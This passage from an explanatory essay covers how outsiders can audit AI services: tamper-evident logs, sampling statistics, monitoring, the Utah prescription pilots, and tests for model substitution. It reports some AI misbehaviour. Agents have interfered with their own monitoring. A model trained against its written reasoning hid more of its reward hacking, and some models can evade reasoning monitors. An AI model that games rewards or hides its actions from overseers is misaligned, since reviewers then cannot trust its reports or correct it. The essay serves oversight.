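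Suppose the retailer wants to prove to the kettle customer that her request is entry 3. She has a copy of the entry, and she gets the root from the auditor. The retailer sends her the hashes H4, H(1-2) and H(5-8). She computes H3 from her own entry and combines it with H4 to get H(3-4). Combining that with H(1-2) gives her H(1-4), and combining that with H(5-8) gives her a root. If it matches the auditor's, her entry is in the log. She can check this without seeing anyone else's request.

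The proof takes one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level, so a proof for a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes. The retailer's 36.5 million decisions a year would need 26 hashes, and a billion entries would need about 30. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

The auditor can use the same tree to check that the log has only grown. If she saved the root when there were four entries, she has H(1-4). After four more entries, the retailer sends her H(5-8). She combines the two, and if the result is the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

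### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of such logs protects web browsing. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Dozens of organisations, called certificate authorities, issue certificates, and a browser will generally accept a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts, so one careless authority can endanger every site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them, for Google, was used to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. It took several weeks for a user to notice a warning and report it.

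Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, traditionally 24 hours, and the website presents these promises along with the certificate. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox now require them too. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but those browsers will reject it.

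The logs hold the certificates themselves, including the web addresses, public key, issuer and validity dates. Anyone can read the logs. Website owners watch for certificates they did not request, often through a company that sends alerts, and researchers look for authorities that break the rules. Other programs check the logs for errors, and in 2021 one such check showed that a log run by the authority DigiCert no longer matched its published root, apparently because a hardware fault had flipped a single bit. Browser makers had to stop relying on that log for new certificates.

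The system has exposed serious failures. In September 2015 Google found in the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec described it as a test and initially reported 23 such certificates. After Google found more, Symantec searched again and reported another 164 for registered domains and 2,458 for unregistered ones. In early 2017 a researcher found over a hundred more improper certificates in the logs. After an investigation, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018.

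In a later case, unauthorised certificates were recorded in the log, but nobody was checking the relevant entries. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve of them between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the address of a popular service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Although Cloudflare sells certificate monitoring, it learned of them only in September 2025, after someone raised the matter in public. It admitted that its monitoring had not covered certificates for numerical addresses, and that it had left some alerts off because there were too many.

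Certificates are unusually easy to monitor because Google knows which ones it asked for and so can recognise a false one. The retailer has no comparable list of correct refund decisions. Its log also could not be public, because it contains customers' messages.

The retailer could still set its payment software to reject any refund without a signed receipt from the log, as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. It could also send every customer such a receipt with the agent's reply. A customer who was refused a refund could then demand proof that the log contains the refusal. Refusals leave no bank record, and the receipt would partly make up for that.

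### What a tamper-evident log can miss

A Merkle tree protects only the entries that reach it. If the software drops a request, or an employee turns off logging for an hour, the remaining entries still form a consistent tree. An agent with enough access might also interfere with its own monitoring, as some have done. Such gaps would be visible if a separate system numbered each request before the agent received it. Comparing the log with the payment ledger also helps, but neither precaution reveals an entry that was false when it was recorded.

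A dishonest retailer could also keep two logs, showing one tree to the auditor and another to the regulator. Each tree would pass every test described above, and the auditor and regulator would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Certificate Transparency's designers expected readers of the logs to exchange roots, but the methods proposed for this were never widely used. Chrome instead requires promises from logs with different operators, so a successful deception would generally need more than one operator to cooperate. The retailer could provide similar protection by sending each day's root to several outsiders at once or by publishing it.

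A permanent record is hard to reconcile with privacy. Refund requests contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and European law often gives people the right to have such data erased. A common solution is to put only hashes in the tree and keep the text elsewhere, so that the retailer can delete the text without changing the tree. The software should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can identify a short entry such as "refused, $40" by hashing likely guesses. Once the text is deleted, an inspector can confirm only that an entry existed, not whether the decision was right.

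### Whether to trust a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An inspector would want this text in the log because it may show, for example, why an agent refused a refund. But a model can leave things it did out of this text, and training can make such omissions more common.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind. During a training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

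*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. An inspector who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating was becoming rarer when it was probably becoming more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

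The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so 36.4% is not an estimate of how often a deployed service hides something. But 11.2% of the shortcuts were already silent at the start of training, so the penalty made an existing problem worse.

Google's policy is to avoid training models against its monitors, so that the models' written reasoning stays useful for detecting bad behaviour. The report calls monitoring this reasoning one of Google's most effective techniques, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the report. The commentary concludes that the Argon model can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

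Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning to the system that scores it in training. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. Customers of an AI company have no easy way to know whether a similar error affected the model they use, and the company may not know either.

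The refund agent's reasoning is useful for deciding which cases to investigate. If the reasoning includes "I checked the order date" but the log contains no call to the order lookup tool, the inspector should trust the record of tool calls, because ordinary software writes it.

### Reading 100,000 entries a day

Nobody can read the whole log by hand. At five minutes an entry, one day's requests would take more than 8,000 hours. The retailer will probably use software, perhaps another language model, to flag suspicious decisions for a person to check.

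Suppose that 10 of the day's 100,000 decisions are real failures, and that the software detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. It catches 9 of the 10 failures, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 correct decisions. A person therefore receives about 1,009 flags, more than 99% of which are false.

Checking all the flags takes about 84 hours, a full working day for ten or eleven people. About one flag in 112 would be a real failure, so the reviewers could easily start dismissing flags without much thought.

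How useful the flags are depends heavily on how common failures are and on the rate of false alarms:

| Daily failures | False-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 998 | 15% |

The last row uses the failure rate of 0.2% from the earlier sample of 2,000 decisions. The same software looks much better there only because failures are more common. If the retailer improves its agent, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even though the monitoring is as good as before.

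The result in the second row may be hard to achieve, since stricter criteria for flagging usually miss more real failures. Alternatively, a second program could check the 1,009 flagged cases. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first program's, about 18 flags would remain, of which 8 would be real. However, two language models reading the same text may well make the same mistakes, and the second check would then remove far fewer false alarms.

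Even the original software finds far more failures than random sampling would. The 1,009 entries it flags contain 9 failures, while a random sample of the same size would contain 0.1 on average.

The retailer needs to know the software's error rates to calculate these figures. It can estimate the false alarm rate from the flags that people check and the number of decisions. The detection rate is harder to estimate because the missed failures are among the 98,991 unflagged decisions. The retailer can plant entries with known errors and count how many the software finds, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It can also have people read a random sample of unflagged entries, but with one failure among nearly 99,000, they would need a very large sample to have a good chance of finding it.

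## How many cases must an inspector examine?

How many decisions an inspector must examine depends mainly on how rare a failure she wants to rule out. The total number of decisions the service makes hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 3,000 decisions is about as informative for a year's work as for a month's.

### A sample without failures

Suppose the refund agent fails in a share *p* of cases, and failures are independent. A randomly chosen case is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* cases are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, this is about 5%. An inspector who finds no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This means that if the rate were higher, the inspector would find no failures in a sample of that size less than one time in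 twenty.

The limit *p* for a sample of *n* cases satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Cases, all correct | Failure rate is below | Failures a day this still allows | Hours of checking at five minutes a case |
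|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 8 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 | 42 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 25,000 |

If an agent handles 100,000 requests a day, an inspector who finds no failures in 3,000 cases still cannot rule out 100 failures a day. To show that the agent fails less than once a day, the inspector would have to check as many cases as it handles in three days. These failure rates are upper limits, and the actual rate may be much lower than the sample can prove.

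### Allowing some failures

An inspector who insists on a sample with no failures will reject many good services. If she requires a failure rate below 0.1% and examines 3,000 cases, a service with a rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, still has a 45% chance of at least one failure.

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked on the same problem in the 1920s, when they needed to judge batches of telephone parts from samples. Their method, acceptance sampling, allows a few failures in a larger sample. The inspector sets the sample size and the number of failures allowed in advance.

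| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance that a service failing 0.1% of the time passes | Chance that a service failing 0.02% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 5% | 87% |
| 9,150 | 4 | 5% | 96% |

All three plans are equally likely to fail the bad service, and the larger samples are more likely to pass the good one. But checking 9,150 cases takes about 760 hours.

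The inspector has to keep to the numbers she fixed. If the retailer can demand a fresh sample of 3,000 after each failed inspection, a service with a failure rate of 0.1% has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The retailer also can't correct the one failure she found and call the sample clean, because the failures outside the sample remain.

The inspector can apply the same mathematics to the earlier sample of 2,000 decisions, which had four failures. The estimated failure rate was 0.2%, but the inspector can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.46%, or 460 failures a day.

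### Cases that fail together

The rule of three assumes that each case is a separate piece of evidence. But the refund agent's failures may come in groups. For example, the agent might misread the return policy for one brand of kettle and get every request about that brand wrong.

Suppose the inspector picks 60 products at random and checks 50 requests for each, 3,000 in all. If requests about the same product always succeed or fail together, she learns only as much as she would from 60 independent cases, and a sample with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Usually the results for a product are less alike than that, and statisticians adjust for the similarity by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike its members are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 50 and *r* = 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The 3,000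 cases then give as much information as about 510 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would give.

A count of test requests is especially likely to overstate the number of independent cases. An inspector who has a language model write 3,000 variations on 20 complaints may have little more than 20 independent cases. Sending one request 3,000 times gives a precise failure rate for that request but almost no information about others.

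### Sampling the riskiest cases

An inspector can find more failures by sampling the requests where they are likely to be. Suppose the agent fails on 100 requests a day, and 80 of those failures are among the 5,000 requests that involve large sums or disputed damage. The failure rate is 1.6% in this group and about 0.02% in the rest. A random sample of 3,000 requests from the whole log would contain three failures on average, while a random sample of 3,000 from the risky group would contain 48.

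This is a good way to find faults to repair, but it would give the inspector an overall failure rate of 1.6%, sixteen times the true figure. She can correct for this by sampling both groups and weighting the results by the size of each. Suppose she checks 1,500 cases from each group and finds 24 failures in the risky group and none in the other. Her estimate is 80 failures a day, all in the risky group. But 1,500 cases without a failure show only that the other group's rate is below 0.2%, which could still mean up to 190 failures a day among its 95,000 requests, so more of the uncertainty now comes from the group that looked safe.

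The inspector may also misjudge which requests are risky. If she ranks requests by the amount paid out, she will miss customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

### Utah's prescription pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah let an AI service from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The service scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Physicians review fewer of its decisions as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

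| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case involving an escalation or a side effect |

If physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three would put the error rate below 3%. After 500 clean cases, the limit would be 0.6%, or six bad prescriptions in every thousand. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that could kill.

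The pilot, however, allows some disagreement between physicians and the service. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the service can advance if physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it misses no "hard stops", which are rules that should prevent it from prescribing, for example to someone who is pregnant. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. If they disagree with 25 of 500, it could still be about 7%.

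A service that deserves to pass can also fail on a sample of 100 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. If its true agreement rate in the pilot were 96%, it would have about a one in five chance of scoring below 95% on 100 cases.

Very few patients may test the requirement of no missed hard stops, even though it sounds stricter. If only 10 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the AI, a perfect record means it handled 10 cases correctly. A system that misses a quarter of hard stops would still get all 10 right about 6% of the time. Testers could learn much more by writing several hundred cases that should each trigger a hard stop. Nolla did test its system before the launch. Its chief medical advisor, quoted in KSL's *Utah pilot lets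 artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, said the tests covered more than 10,000 cases.

Agreement rates also count a harmless difference of opinion about a cream the same as a dangerous mistake. In an earlier pilot, Utah allowed an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It says that Doctronic graded the AI's disagreements with clinicians by medical risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The office had received no reports of serious incidents, but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

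Utah later changed Doctronic's sampling rule so that the AI must complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, rather than 250 in total, before it can move to lighter review. This change is sensible because 250 clean renewals of common drugs would provide almost no evidence about a rarely prescribed one. But 250 clean cases in a group are still consistent with an error rate of about 1.2%.

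In the last stage of the acne pilot, a bad prescription has a 90% chance of escaping the routine monthly review, so the state depends on patients to report side effects. Severe side effects must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Despite similar safeguards in the Doctronic pilot, Utah's medical licensing board warned that the AI would authorise refills without adequate clinical oversight, but the state declined to suspend the pilot, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

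### Auditing an election without trusting the software

Election officials can sometimes get strong evidence about an election result by examining a few hundred ballots, even if they know nothing about the software that counted the votes. They need a paper ballot for each vote that the voter could check and the software cannot change.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, called this property software independence. A voting system has it if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. A system that scans paper ballots can meet this definition. A touch-screen machine without paper doesn't, because if its software misrecords the votes, there is nothing to compare the total with. Rivest and Wack recommended avoiding such systems.

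A risk-limiting audit uses paper ballots to check who won an election. Suppose machines count a million ballots and report 510,000 votes for Alice and 490,000 for Bob. Officials want at most a 5% chance of confirming Alice if she did not win.

1. Alice leads by 20,000 votes. Each ballot that the machines misread can shift the margin by at most two votes, when a vote for Bob became a vote for Alice.
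2. If Alice did not really win, the machines therefore misread at least 10,000 ballots, or 1% of the total.
3. Officials draw ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of that same ballot. If 1% were wrong, 299 ballots would all match with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%.
4. If all 299 match, they confirm the result. If some do not, they draw more, and if the evidence remains weak they count every ballot by hand.

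In practice, officials start with a slightly larger sample so that one small discrepancy does not force them to continue. Colorado carried out the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017. Officials need about 600 ballots for a margin of 1% and about 60 for a margin of 10%. They also need a machine record to match to each paper ballot. Without one, they can only check whether the sampled ballots favour Alice, which takes about 15,000 ballots on average at a margin of 2%.

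The audit is reliable only if the paper ballots accurately record the votes. Officials have to show that they kept every ballot and that nobody added any. If a machine prints the ballot, voters also have to read it before they cast it.

Some AI services have a record that could play the part of the paper:

| Service | Record that the AI does not write | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Bank's record of payments | Whether refusals were right |
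| Transcribing court hearings | Sound recording | Words that nobody can make out |
| Reading invoices | Supplier's original invoice | Whether the goods arrived |
| Driverless cars | Police reports, insurance claims | Near misses |
| Sorting CVs | Later work of the people hired | How rejected applicants would have done |
| Giving personal advice | Usually none | Whether the advice was good |

An inspector can check a transcription service by comparing random passages with the recording, without considering how the model works. With CV sorting and refused refunds, the missing evidence is about the people the system may have harmed.

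Even when inspectors find no errors, they need a larger sample for most AI services than for an election. Alice still wins if the machines misread a few thousand ballots, so the audit only has to rule out an error rate of 1%. The refund agent decides 100,000 cases a day and each error affects a customer, so its audit has to rule out a much lower rate.

### How many miles show that a driverless car is safe?

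Driverless cars show how much evidence rare harms require. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied the rule of three to them. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a company would need to drive them 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the company would need about 435 million miles.

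Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It is still too early to isolate fatal crashes in the data, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Less severe crashes are more frequent, so the same miles are much stronger evidence about them:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
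|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. By chance alone, the count could easily have been 1 or 8, but even 8 would be 86% fewer than 58. Waymo has therefore driven far enough to show a large reduction in serious crashes, but not its exact size.

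The comparison also depends on the human figures. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that US law requires it to file, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the main conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and its cities have little snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller.

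The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to police. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure. The finding is considerably more credible because researchers outside the company got a similar result, although they had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

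Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and the institute counted only 64 driverless crashes across all four cities. A sample can be large enough for a firm overall conclusion but too small for conclusions about each city.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company that cannot wait for millions of cases may be able to measure how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues proposed estimating the probability that a model will do something forbidden in response to each test request, whereas ordinary testing records only whether it did. Testers can calculate the chance of a particular forbidden answer from the model's next-word probabilities, even if that chance is one in a billion.

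The forecast uses the highest of these probabilities. Suppose the worst of 100 test requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a forbidden answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Testing ten times as many requests has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000, a day's work for the refund agent, will have a 1 in 10 chance. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no forbidden answers.

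Jones and colleagues found that such patterns could predict behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This improves on the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit. But the forecast assumes that the test requests resemble those of real users and that the pattern continues beyond the tested range. It also can't predict a failure whose trigger appears in none of the test requests.

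### Monitoring without a fixed sample

Vadlamani and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring because a service may change after the inspector takes a sample. The inspector examines some cases every day and regularly reassesses whether the evidence of a violation has become strong enough to act on.

She cannot simply repeat an ordinary test every day. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good service has a nearly 80% chance of at least one false alarm within a month. A sequential test avoids this by adding up the evidence as it arrives. Suppose that a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 0.3% is not, and that a person checks 200 random decisions a day:

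1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each failure multiplies it by 3, because failures are three times as likely at the higher rate.
3. Each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.998, because correct decisions are slightly less likely at the higher rate.
4. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 100.

For a service with a failure rate of 0.1%, the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. If the rate is really 0.3%, the alarm takes about three weeks on average to go off, and at 1% it takes about three days.

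This test can be slow to detect a fault that develops after a good start. A thousand correct decisions in a row reduce the score to about 0.14, and after a good year it would be so low that a new fault could go unnoticed for months. Inspectors can prevent this delay by never letting the score fall below 1. Doing so removes the guarantee about false alarms, although with these figures they would still be more than a year apart on average.

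Even continuous monitoring can't make 200 cases a day detect a failure that happens once in a million.

### Random inspection as a deterrent

An inspector who examines few cases can still influence the rest if the company fears being caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968. Cheating does not pay, for a company that cares only about money, if

chance of inspection × chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

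Suppose the retailer deliberately sets its agent to refuse 1% of customers who deserve a $40 refund. The retailer then keeps $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million a year. An inspector who draws 3,000 decisions from the year's log would get about 30 of these refusals, so she is practically certain to notice if she can recognise them. If she inspects every retailer every year, any penalty above $14.6 million removes the profit. If she inspects one retailer in ten each year, the penalty has to exceed $146 million.

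Cheating on a smaller scale is harder to detect. If the agent wrongly refuses only 0.01% of customers, the retailer gains $146,000 a year, and a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of containing at least one of these refusals. With one retailer in ten inspected, the penalty would have to exceed about $5.6 million to deter this, nearly 40 times the gain. A court might well consider that excessive for what looks like a single mistake.

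These figures assume that the inspector recognises every wrongful refusal. If the log gives a plausible but false reason for half of them, the inspector is about half as likely to detect small-scale cheating, and the penalty has to nearly double to compensate. A very large penalty has less effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying it. Inspecting more often then works better, and choosing retailers at random keeps them from behaving well only when they expect an inspection.

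A penalty also gives the company a reason to look for faults it doesn't know about, but the agent's accidental errors become rarer only if the company's staff find and fix their causes.

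## How can an outsider check which model is running?

Even a large sample of refund decisions is evidence only about the model that made them. A gaming inspector can check a slot machine's software by comparing its signature with the approved one, but a customer of an AI service sees only the model's name and its answers.

A provider can save money by serving a different model from the one advertised (model substitution) or by storing the model's weights, the numbers set in training, with fewer digits (quantization). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money that customers cannot see, such as cutting the model's reasoning short, dropping part of a long conversation or reusing an answer to a similar request.

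There is good evidence of substitution among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model) at three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Its fingerprinting test sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints failed. In trials with known models, the test wrongly failed endpoints 3% of the time, so about one failure would be expected if all 24 served the advertised model. But four of the eleven matched a more expensive model than the one advertised, which suggests careless routing or errors in the test.

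In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one interface. Their classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

### What the auditor has to test

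Let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to request x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the endpoint gives it. The auditor wants to know whether P and Q are equal for the requests that customers send, but she can only draw samples from Q. A good test has a low false-alarm rate and high power, meaning that it usually flags the endpoint when P and Q differ.

Asking the endpoint which model it runs is unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models hidden instructions saying that they were Llama, made by Meta. The researchers could then identify the models far less often by asking. Without such instructions, models could usually name their family, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time.

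### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. Their test works on tokens, the words and parts of words that models process:

1. The auditor chooses 25 requests, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs for the model to continue.
2. She collects about ten answers to each from the endpoint and ten from a trusted copy of the model.
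3. For each pair of answers to the same request, she counts the positions where both have the same token.
4. She averages these counts within the endpoint's answers, within the copy's answers, and between the two groups. The distance is the sum of the two within-group averages minus twice the average between groups.
5. She shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, she flags the endpoint.

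Suppose two answers from the same group agree at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different groups agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both groups came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

With ten answers per request, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It almost always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

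In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Quantization or unusual settings could have caused the flags, so they do not show fraud. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the companies did not see the results before publication.

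*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends each request to the endpoint only once, because a request repeated ten times is easy to recognise as a test. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same request on a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy to score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were. The auditor then ranks the endpoint's answer among the other 100. If the endpoint runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from 100 requests should be spread evenly. If it runs another model, the ranks tend to bunch together, often at the end where the chosen tokens were furthest down the list.

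Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's power over every share of substituted answers from 0% to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05. Theirs scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against models stored with 4 bits per weight, but only 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit versions. It scored at least 0.86 when the model had hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules.

The rank test needs a copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For a closed model, an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, but she has nothing independent to compare the developer's answers with. If the refund agent's provider serves its own closed model, these tests cannot confirm that the model is the one advertised.

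### Why honest endpoints look different

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips and programs add in different orders. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too.

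Cai and colleagues compared commercial endpoints with their own copies of two models on 100 requests, with random sampling switched off, and no answers matched exactly. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) isolated one cause of such mismatches by running the same models on several inference engines, the programs that carry out a model's calculations. The choice of engine could change the output even with identical weights and settings.

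Trivial formatting differences can also affect a test's result. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's test flagged one endpoint every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

An honest endpoint may match any of many legitimate configurations. The auditor has to set a threshold loose enough for all of them to pass, which also lets more dishonest endpoints pass.

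### Why substituting a few answers is hard to detect

If a provider answers a share ρ of requests with another model A instead of the advertised model P, the endpoint's output distribution is Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρA. Gao's distance is then proportional to ρ², so substituting 10% of answers produces one hundredth of the distance that substituting all of them would. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

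Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, count unusual answers instead of averaging over all of them. Their test has three steps:

1. A copy of the advertised model measures how surprising each answer is, compared with what it would expect from its own answers. The result is a score in standard deviations.
2. The auditor chooses one temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, so that the scores for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most differences that affect every answer, as honest settings usually do.
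3. She counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest configurations would normally produce. The threshold was between five and eight answers out of 200.

The researchers tried the test on 26 ordinary endpoints that they took to be honest, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most models. This table gives the chance of detecting substitution for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with 200 ordinary requests:

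| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same substitute model on different servers, so the test's power can depend heavily on the serving setup. Doubling the number of requests did not help in the last case.

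The two earlier tests, adapted and calibrated to pass the same honest configurations, never detected 10% substitution. API-TAIL's developers adapted the tests, which may have favoured API-TAIL, but a further check with ten answers per request gave the same result.

All these methods are reliable only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognises a test could answer it with the genuine model. Auditors can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by making their requests look ordinary.

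A cooperative provider can make the auditor's work easier. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the auditor knows the seed that determined the provider's random choices, so she can check the tokens the endpoint chose instead of comparing distributions. Attestation and cryptographic proof require more cooperation, but they can provide evidence about an individual answer.

### Attestation

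Attestation, or signed evidence from hardware, is the closest equivalent to a slot machine's signature check. It relies on a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A typical check works like this:

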